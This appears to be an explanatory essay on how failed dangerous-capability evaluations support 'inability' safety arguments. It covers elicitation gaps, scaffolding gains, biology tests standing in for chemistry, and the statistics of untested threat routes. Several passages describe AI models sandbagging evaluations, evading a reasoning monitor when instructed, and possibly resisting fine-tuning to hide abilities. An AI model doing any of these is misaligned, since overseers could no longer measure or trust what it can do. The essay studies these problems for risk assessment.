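# What failed hazard evaluations show about AI threat routes nobody tested

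## What do dangerous-capability evaluations test, and what do they leave out?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network on its own. Developers run these tests before they release a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. In a *failed* evaluation, the model does not show the dangerous ability, which is the reassuring result. If the model fails badly enough, the developer can argue that it is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards.

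Dangerous-capability evaluations cover few subjects, mostly biological and chemical weapons, cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. Severe harm could also come through routes that developers list but hardly test, or that nobody has thought of yet. A developer who calls a model safe because it is weak usually assumes that it is too weak to cause severe harm through those routes as well. How far that assumption holds depends first on what a failed test covers.

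A *hazard domain* is a broad area in which AI could cause severe harm, such as biology or cyber operations. Each domain contains many *threat routes*, which are specific paths from a model's abilities to severe harm, each with an actor, a series of steps and a target. In biology, one route is a lone graduate following a chatbot's instructions to make a known pathogen, and another is a funded laboratory using a model to design a new one. The graduate needs patient explanation of published methods, while the laboratory needs original design work, so a model could greatly help one without helping the other. The *hazard space* is all the routes in all the domains, including those nobody has named. Developers usually report their results by domain, but each test applies to only one or a few routes.

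### From a feared outcome to a test score

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety Cases* how developers design such a test. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. To make one, developers start with an unacceptable outcome, such as terrorists using the model to develop a bioweapon. They then identify a strategy that would lead to it. In the paper's example, the terrorist asks a chatbot for a detailed recipe. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the developers design a *proxy task*, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. In this case, the model answers a set of questions related to bioweapon development, and the developers watch for accuracy above 50%. They also use careful prompting, extra tools or further training to bring out the model's best performance. This step is called *elicitation*,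 and a low score means little without it.

The same paper applies the scheme to two other threats. In the first, a model gathers destructive power by itself, earning money and copying itself across the internet. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the second, a model steals the weights of a more powerful one (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). The proxy task is to spot flaws in a login system from a list of relevant information.

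Each stage leaves something out. A model's poor score on the quiz is evidence about the threat from the terrorist with the recipe. It is much weaker evidence about the threat from a trained chemist who needs help finding out why a batch failed, although both cases belong to the same broad domain and a developer might file them under one heading. Clymer and colleagues present their examples as illustrations rather than a full list of threats.

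The argument that developers build on failed tests is the *inability argument*: the model could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions. Clymer and colleagues compare it to saying that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. A control argument, by contrast, would be that the robber is in jail. For the infant version to work, six things have to be true:

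1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, has found strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the outcome if nothing restricted the model.
2. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
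5. The model will go on failing while it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the model at finding strategies.

Most of these premises concern strategies already on the red team's list. The requirement of a competitive red team concerns the list itself, and the argument about untested routes depends almost entirely on it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors," so the developer needs the weaker claim that real attackers will not do much better. Supporting that claim requires the developer to say who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want a catastrophe. For strategies that the model might devise itself, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well it plans, which already means using a tested ability to draw conclusions about routes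 nobody has written down.

Developers still need this premise. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out the claims behind the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of those claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient."

Because the premises are hard to establish exactly, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a *margin of safety*. This is the distance between what a model can do now and the *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a threat route becomes a serious risk. To measure it, developers test the model on components or easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model manages only an easy hacking exercise, and the threshold is an unaided attack on a real network, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the two. It must be large enough to cover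 any gains in ability after the test, whether from better prompts, new tools, or training by people who obtained the weights. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has such a large margin that nobody needs to check each premise.

Strong models cannot have such margins for every dangerous capability. The paper rates dangerous-capability evaluations as able to give strong assurance but weak at scaling to more capable systems, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

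### Failures that come from weak elicitation

A model can score low because it lacks the ability being tested or because the testers failed to draw that ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a well-documented example from an earlier generation of models. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws, includes buffer overflows, errors that let data spill outside the memory set aside for it and that an attacker can use to take over a program. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model new *scaffolding*, the software that surrounds a model, gives it tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

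If a developer had set the capability threshold at half of the flaws, the first result would have appeared to leave a margin of 45 percentage points. A change of software would have eliminated that margin without anyone retraining the model. Scaffolding does not require access to a model's weights, so attackers can build it too.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that when a model passes a test, it has at least the ability it showed, but that a failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of the model. They add that a model with partial skill at several components of a task might pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt, so even failure on the components is less reassuring than it looks.

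Fine-tuning is the usual way to check for hidden skills, because a model that already has a skill should pick up the task quickly from a few demonstrations. Clymer and colleagues turn to it partly because they worry that models will *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose. They treat it as the best available check but list ways it could mislead. The model might be able to do the task by a method the demonstrations don't show. The training might go wrong, or the examples might be too few or too alike. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training to keep its abilities hidden.

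How much this weakens the inability argument depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do, which is difficult but possible in principle. For harm from a model acting on its own, evaluators need to find the model's full ability, and human testers may never manage that. Barnett and Thiergart also think it possible, though very uncertain, that later models will need less scaffolding because developers train them directly for long tasks. If so, a jump from 5% to 71% would be less likely now. That single case doesn't establish the typical size of the error, but it does show that the reliability of a margin depends on how well evaluators draw out the model's abilities.

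OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, treats the result of a one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI also says it has treated models as past a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out.

### What developers test now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked categories, which the company measures for each major release: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists five research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI considers these capabilities potentially severe, but they did not meet its criteria for tracking, in some cases because nobody could yet measure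 them rigorously.

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model at *High* significantly increases an existing risk; in biology, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model at *Critical* opens a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, that includes finding unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and writing working attacks on them, with no human involved. The later Frontier Governance Framework has a somewhat different set of four categories: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

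Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, which Anthropic's reports label CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The third concerns misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. The fourth concerns models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

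| Area | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tracked | Three tiers; tests take priority | Two thresholds |
| Chemical weapons | Tracked, with biological tests as the indicator | Same tiers as biology; lower priority for tests | Same two thresholds |
| Cyber operations | Tracked | Three tiers | No threshold |
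| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Several research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | On the list, but threat models still in development | No separate threshold |
| Manipulation | Not on the list | Exploratory | No threshold |
| Research in energy, robotics and weapons | Not on the list | Not on the list | On the list, but tests cover AI research only |

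The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets it at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic reserves its policy for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A route that might kill a few hundred people therefore counts as severe only under the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, seemingly for a similar reason, though the company runs cyber tests and publishes the scores. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd to leave cyber out of the core threat models, but grants the argument that cyber risk alone may not be catastrophic enough.

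Some listed hazard areas have few tests of their own. OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. This may be a sensible use of limited effort, but it means that a model's failure in chemistry is sometimes presumed from its failure in biology. OpenAI states that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting because much of the necessary knowledge is secret, and it points to physical obstacles such as access to fissile material. Those obstacles would hold back an attacker using any model, so they provide a different kind of reassurance from a failed test.

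For manipulation, OpenAI thinks that monitoring a model after release often suits the problem better than testing it beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the models, describes a test in which the model ran influence campaigns. A version trained to comply with every request scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But the test had probably become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones, and its targets were simulated people, so Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive. A developer can't cite that result as either a failure or proof of danger.

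Anthropic names research outside AI as an area of danger but does not currently test for it, partly because AI research probably suits current models better and is easier to assess. Evaluations also leave out threat routes that no one has described. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model, also trained on genomic data, that notices a biological threat human experts would miss, so no red team could have written a proxy task for it.

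### Where "too weak" is still the argument

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the tracked areas. Later that year, it decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry. As of late 2026, a model's inability is still enough to argue that it is safe for some thresholds, but no longer for others.

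Developers can no longer rule out that their models could help with known biological and chemical weapons, at least at the frontier. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as High capability in this area, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. Both companies now depend on safeguards against this risk, and safeguards can lapse without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

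When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it rated the models' cybersecurity capability High but below Critical. In its tests, the two strongest versions found flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets on their own. This was a classic inability argument. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, and introduced stricter isolation and monitoring. The two judgments were about two months apart, so anyone who had read the July result as a forecast would have had very little time to prepare.

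Anthropic likewise relies on safeguards for the general release of its strongest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model, and that strong cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer the Fable version to everyone. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. Testing is also limited when the case for safety rests on a model's good behaviour rather than its inability to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

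Whether a model lacks the necessary capability still matters when assessing the risk of new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has repeatedly judged, with varying confidence, that its models fall short of CB-2, its threshold for such weapons. In June 2026, it called the question "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be below the threshold in July, and Mythos 5.1 in September "with some uncertainty."

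*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes November evidence from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment," such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

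The argument that the model lacks CB-2 capability now rests more on its poor judgment than on gaps in its knowledge. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold but complains that outsiders don't know which score would have put it above. Without that score, they can't measure how far below the threshold it is.

The claim about AI research is weaker still. OpenAI placed all the GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement, and Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 well below its own researchers and engineers. But according to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that scores have reached the top of the scale. Anthropic now relies less on failed tests than on its staff's experience of the model's shortcomings and on measurements of the pace of progress.

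Under Anthropic's policy, one way to cross the threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly due to automation. Mowshowitz objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short, and cites an estimate by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, that AI is speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and perhaps by as much as three. The estimate and the threshold may not measure the same thing, since the policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Even so, Anthropic no longer has the comfortable margin that Clymer and colleagues had in mind.

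For smaller models, the argument can be a simple comparison with a stronger model. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If the stronger model is below the threshold, the weaker one should be too. This comparison is sound for the tests that both models took. If neither was tested on a particular threat route, Mythos 5's capability there is also unknown, so Sonnet 5's lower scores on other tests are weak evidence about that route.

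## Why might a failed test count against a route nobody tested?

A low score on biology questions is not in itself evidence about hacking, still less about a danger that nobody has named. It becomes evidence only if ability in biology tends to go with ability elsewhere. A developer who relies on this is making an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model fails well-elicited tests in some hazard domains.
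2. Something links those domains to the untested threat routes, so that a model too weak for the tested routes is too weak for the others as well.
3. Therefore, the model cannot cause severe harm through any untested route.

The argument depends on the link in the second premise. Without one, a developer can learn nothing about the untested routes, even from perfect tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, mentions an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool meant to make molecules less toxic and got it to make them more toxic. A tool like that would fail every hacking test and every quiz on laboratory methods, because it works on molecules and can't answer questions. Those failures would be genuine, but they shouldn't reassure anyone that the tool is safe. A link is more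 plausible for a large language model, which learns biology, programming and much else in one course of training.

The first premise can also fail in a way that matters more for conclusions across domains, because a single hidden cause, such as sandbagging, could make a model fail tests in several of them. Those failures would then not be separate pieces of evidence. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also instructed it to evade detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it got wrong on purpose. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but not that it does so unprompted. If a model did sandbag unprompted, testing it in more domains would give developers more false reassurance.

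### Four possible links

The simplest reason would be that the tested domains are a fair sample of all hazards. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning within a standard test set, where a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. Extending it to untested routes requires assuming that developers did not pick domains where failure was more likely than elsewhere.

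The link could also be a common cause. If the same general ability drives performance in every domain, a model that is weak in several is probably weak in the rest. This inference holds only if general ability is large compared with domain-specific ability, and if the untested routes are about as demanding as the tested ones.

A developer might instead argue that if the model fails in its strongest domain, it should fail in all the others. The developer then has to know which domain is strongest, counting those nobody tested, and has to assume that no other route requires much less capability.

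The model may instead lack a *prerequisite skill*, an ability that a route requires and that no person or tool can supply. Long-term planning is a natural candidate. Lacking a skill counts against all the untested routes only if every one of them requires it, including those where a human attacker does the planning.

The arguments from the strongest domain and from a missing skill are deductive, so their conclusions must be true if their assumptions are. Those assumptions are hard to establish. The arguments from a fair sample and from a common cause give only a probability, even when their assumptions hold.

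### "Less likely" and "ruled out"

The argument's conclusion is that *no* untested route works, and a single exception would make it false. A developer who has shown that a model fails on thirty routes has not shown that it fails on the thirty-first. It is easier to show that a model is dangerous, since one working route proves that it can cause severe harm.

A failed test can still lower the probability that a model could carry out an untested route. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could carry out a particular untested route. Suppose also that models with this ability fail the existing tests 30% of the time, while models without it fail them 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and 60 of those would fail. Of the 800 without it, 720 would fail. So 60 of the 780 failing models, or about 8%, could carry out the route, compared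 with 20% of all the models.

In this invented case, the failed tests reduce the chance of danger from 20% to 8%. The size of the drop depends on the ratio between the two failure rates, here 30 to 90. Multiplying the odds before the tests (1 to 4) by that ratio gives the odds afterwards (1 to 12). If both kinds of model failed equally often, the ratio would be one and the chance would stay at 20%. To rule the route out, the developer would need to know that a model with the ability never fails the tests.

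The 8% also applies to only one route, while the conclusion covers all of them. Small chances on many routes can add up to a large overall chance, and how large depends on how strongly the model's abilities on those routes are correlated.

OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although a high score does not prove that it has. This makes sense when a test is easier than the dangerous task and covers a step the task requires, because a model that can't do that step can't do the task. On an untested route, however, nobody has shown that the tested step is part of the route.

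### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

OpenAI makes this inference when it uses biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons. A footnote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies this practice to both the High and Critical thresholds, so OpenAI classifies a model in chemistry by its results in biology.

Novices in chemistry and biology both have to find reliable methods, get materials and equipment, follow a procedure exactly and work out what went wrong when it fails. Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems as giving similar kinds of help in both fields, such as instructions, troubleshooting and advice on getting past technical and regulatory obstacles. But biologists work with organisms and viruses that can reproduce and have to be kept viable, while chemists have to control reactions, purify the products and handle substances that do not multiply. Researchers also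 use different harmless tasks as proxies. Making a pharmaceutical can stand in for work on a chemical weapon, and growing low-risk bacteria for work on a biological one.

Biological threats are more severe, which is a good reason to spend more effort on biology, but severity has no bearing on whether a model that is poor at virology is also poor at chemistry. Inferring one weakness from the other seems to rely on a common cause, a general scientific ability that a model would use in both fields. It may also rely partly on a prerequisite skill. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI suggests that a main bottleneck for novices is laboratory skill, especially *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people usually get from experience. If so, a model that could not help with laboratory work would be of limited use to a novice in either field.

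OpenAI used eight current tests to place Astra in the joint category. The first four concern the High threshold and the rest concern Critical. On the High tests, OpenAI counted refusals as successes so that a refusal would not be mistaken for inability. For Critical tests that OpenAI also ran on a version of the model without the usual refusals, the table gives the better score.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score | Threshold |
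|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick out every true statement about a laboratory problem | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | Correct serious errors in common published procedures | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that people without hands-on experience find obscure | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Viral shell packaging | Predict which variants of a viral shell will package well | 0.528 | 0.600 |
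| Protein function | Predict how small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry | Rank how well coronavirus proteins get into mammalian cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution (lower is better) | Predict which mutations will appear | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Three of the first four scores are above their thresholds, so OpenAI treats Astra as High in both biology and chemistry. If biology were a poor guide to chemistry, this decision would probably just lead to some unnecessary chemical safeguards. At the Critical level, Astra fell short on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The failed biological tests are meant to reassure people about chemistry as well, and a mistake at this level would mean missing a danger.

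The link is also weakest at the Critical level. Chemists also need to find errors in laboratory procedures, but predicting how a coronavirus enters a cell has little to do with designing a new chemical agent. OpenAI's definition of the threshold is also more about biology than chemistry. One way for a model to reach Critical is to complete the full process of making a biological threat with no human involved, and the definition has no equivalent for a chemical threat. The other way is to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI's example is again a biological agent.

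A defender of the practice could reply that weaker evidence is acceptable in chemistry because less is at stake. This reply is somewhat persuasive under the Preparedness Framework, which sets a high threshold for severe harm. It is less persuasive under the Frontier Governance Framework, because an attack could kill more than 50 people without spreading like an epidemic.

Bengio and colleagues write that chemical risk evaluations have had less attention than biological ones, and they list this among the main gaps in the evidence. They add that developers report results in varying detail, or withhold them because they are sensitive. This makes it hard to check how well biological scores predict chemical ones. The check requires both kinds of score for the same models, so it can't be done with biological scores alone.

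OpenAI still follows the practice. The Astra system card of September 2026 repeats the footnote almost word for word. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) included medicinal chemistry among the model's beneficial capabilities, but the eight tests under the heading for biological and chemical danger were all biological. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, lists evaluations for High and Critical "biological capabilities" under the same joint heading. The rules may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way.

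### Dangers that evaluators did not think of

Chemistry is at least a known hazard. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations have a more basic limit, because evaluators can test only for capabilities they think to investigate. Malicious users, or a model acting by itself, may find a route that no evaluator considered. Fine-tuning does not solve this, because nobody can supply examples of an attack that humans have not yet discovered.

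Barnett and Thiergart also argue that AI abilities may follow a very different pattern from human ones. Models learn from different data and in different ways, and even a model trained only on internet text has seen far more varied material than any person. If this is right, it weakens all four links. Evaluators who choose tests by thinking about human attackers may leave out the very routes that suit an AI. They may also misjudge which domain a model is strongest in, or assume a model needs a skill because people do.

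The Astra results include a small example of a case where the difficulty of tests for people was a poor guide to their difficulty for a model. ProtocolQA uses common published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished ones that depend on laboratory experience. Human experts found TroubleshootingBench harder, with an 80th-percentile score of 36.4%, compared with 54% on ProtocolQA. Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench, where it passed the 80th-percentile threshold, than on ProtocolQA, where it did not. A developer who ran only ProtocolQA could therefore have wrongly concluded, even within a single domain, that a model unable to correct published procedures was unlikely to be able to correct unpublished ones. The comparison is rough because OpenAI recruited separate groups of 19 and 12 experts and the questions differ in style.

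Barnett and Thiergart's remarks on forecasting point to another problem with the common-cause link. Developers hope to see milder precursor skills before dangerous ones, but if a third factor drives both, they could appear at the same time. A closer link between tested and untested abilities makes a failed test stronger evidence that the model also lacks the untested ones, but it also means that a later model may already have them when it first passes.

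The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a failed test can lower the probability of danger, as in the fall from 20% to 8%, even if it sets no upper limit. Their wording leaves room for this, since they say that a failure is not strong evidence "on its own," and a developer with a well-supported link has more than the failure. Their argument also cannot mean that failures never count, because hardly anyone fears GPT-2 even though nobody has tested it on every conceivable route.

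Unlike GPT-2, a model such as Astra exceeds experts on some tests and falls short of them on others, so an untested ability could much more easily be one of its strengths. For such a model, the reply shows that a failed test counts somewhat against an untested route, but how much it counts depends on the evidence connecting the two.

OpenAI has begun to look for abilities that might matter on routes nobody has foreseen. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its description of EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test in which a model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate," which treats creativity as close to a prerequisite skill. A poor result would count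 against routes that depend on new science, but it would be much weaker evidence against routes where an attacker uses well-known methods in a way nobody had considered.

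## Are the tested domains a fair sample of all hazards?

A developer whose model has failed hazard tests in three domains may treat these domains as a sample and conclude that the other hazards are probably harmless too. This works only if the untested threat routes are as likely to be dangerous as the tested ones. If we assume for now that they are, and count each tested domain as a single route, we can use simple statistics to calculate how much evidence the three failures provide about the untested routes.

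### What three failures show if the sample is fair

We can assign each route a difficulty and the model an ability, and call a route dangerous if the model's ability exceeds its difficulty. The developer starts with no idea what share of routes is dangerous, so it treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. This means that if someone ranked the routes by difficulty, the model's ability would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

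When three routes are ranked by difficulty, the model's ability can fall below all of them, above all of them, or in one of the two gaps between them. If these four positions are equally likely, the chance that the model fails on all three routes is 1/4. With four routes there are five positions, so the chance that it fails on all four is 1/5. A model that has already failed on three therefore has a 4/5 chance (1/5 divided by 1/4) of failing on the fourth, which leaves a 1/5 chance that the fourth route is dangerous.

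Adding 20 further routes brings the ranking to 23 routes and 24 places. The chance that all 20 are harmless is 1/24 divided by 1/4, which is 4/24, or about 17%, so the odds are five to one that at least one is dangerous. Raising 4/5 to the 20th power would give only about a 1% chance that all are harmless, but that would ignore what the developer learns along the way, since each further harmless route makes a low ability more likely.

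The developer can also estimate how large the share of dangerous routes might be. If the share is *p*, the chance of three failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³. If every share was equally likely before the tests, weighting each one by this chance and scaling the weights to add up to one gives a probability of (1 − *x*)⁴ that the true share is above *x*. This probability falls to 5% when *x* is about 53%, so after three failures the developer can be 95% sure only that fewer than about 53% of routes are dangerous.

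The classical upper bound, which uses no prior, is slightly higher. It excludes any share *p* that would give three failures less than a 5% chance. That chance is (1 − *p*)³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 63%, making that the upper bound. To bring the bound below 5%, the developer needs 59 failed tests, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048.

| Failed tests, with no dangerous result | Chance that the next route is dangerous | 95% upper bound on the dangerous share (uniform prior) | 95% upper bound (classical) | Chance that 20 further routes are all harmless |
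|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 53% | 63% | 17% |
| 30 | 3% | 9% | 10% | 61% |
| 59 | 2% | 4.9% | just under 5% | 75% |
| 379 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 95% |

A developer could fairly object that the uniform prior gives no special weight to the possibility that *no* route is dangerous, which is what the developer wants to show. Suppose the developer instead starts with even odds that the model is harmless on every route, and uses the uniform prior for the other half. A harmless model always fails all three tests, while under the uniform prior a model fails all three a quarter of the time, so the three failures raise the odds that the model is harmless on every route from even to 4 to 1. The chance that the next route is dangerous is then only 4%, and the chance that all 20 are harmless is 83%.

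Much of that reassurance comes from what was assumed before anyone ran a test. A 50% starting estimate that a model is completely harmless is too low for GPT-2 and probably much too high for a model that outscores experts on some laboratory questions. Three results are too few to settle a disagreement between people whose starting estimates differ so much.

### Why the tested domains are not a random draw

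Statisticians call routes *exchangeable* if swapping the tested ones for untested ones would make no difference to the probabilities. Drawing the routes at random would guarantee this. Developers choose them instead, and OpenAI publishes the rules by which it does so. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible:* someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
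2. *Measurable:* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe:* at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. *Net new:* without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

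These are sensible rules for spending a limited budget, but they favour threat routes that people already understand and know how to test. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired the rules, so pooling several companies' results may not make the sample much fairer.

Such a choice can have a very large effect. If the developer tests the three easiest of the same 23 routes, a model that fails on those will fail on all the others, so the chance that the remaining 20 are harmless is 100%. If the developer tests the three hardest, failure rules out only the top three of the 24 possible levels of the model's ability. The model is harmless on every route at just one of the remaining 21 levels, so the chance is 1/21, or about 5%, compared with 1/24, or about 4%, before any tests. If the three routes are chosen at random, the chance is 17%.

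Developers may well be closer to the first case than to the third. They consult specialists about where a model could give attackers the most help, and they drop areas where AI seems to add little. A model's failure where experts most expected trouble is better evidence than its failure on three routes picked at random. But experts also worry about routes because of how much harm they could cause. A pandemic would be terrible whether or not a model could easily help start one, so choosing by severity does not reliably select the routes where a model could help most easily.

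Requiring that a risk be net new may even select for hazards that are harder for a model to enable. If attackers could not achieve the outcome with the tools of 2021, the model has to supply whatever they lacked, which may be a lot. If attackers were already close to success, the model might need to supply much less. AI would then account for less of the danger, but its help could still be enough to make the attack work.

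The measurability rule weakens the sampling argument most, because it excludes routes whose difficulty nobody knows. For example, OpenAI does not track autonomous replication, because the threat models for it are not yet mature enough. The lack of good tests doesn't show that a route is hard for a model. The last criterion excludes harm that builds slowly and can still be reversed, and tests for sudden attacks are poor evidence about such harm.

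Compared with failure in a randomly chosen domain, a model's failure in biology is stronger evidence against threats from routes that experts considered and thought less promising for an attacker, but weaker evidence against threats from routes that developers left out because they could not define or measure them.

One of OpenAI's rules partly depends on this kind of inference. The company requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any of three tracked categories. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, is a research category rather than a tracked one, so a model below High in all three would not trigger the requirement, however well it could act alone. The rule makes sense for autonomous cyberattacks, since a model that can't mount a serious attack can't mount one unsupervised. But it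 offers no protection if the model's autonomy is dangerous in a way the tracked categories don't cover.

Other developers also concentrate on hazards they have already named. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The median score for identifying risks of any kind was 16%, while a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 47%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may search more widely than its policy requires.

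### How much of the hazard list existing benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks show how lopsided a set of tests can become when nobody chooses it with hazards in mind. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of them widely used, under 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. To check the sorting, experts labelled 597 questions themselves. The model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

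The code also names four systemic risks. Prandi and colleagues worked out which capabilities and tendencies could contribute to each, then added up the questions.

| Systemic risk | Questions on any contributing factor | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on these weapons |
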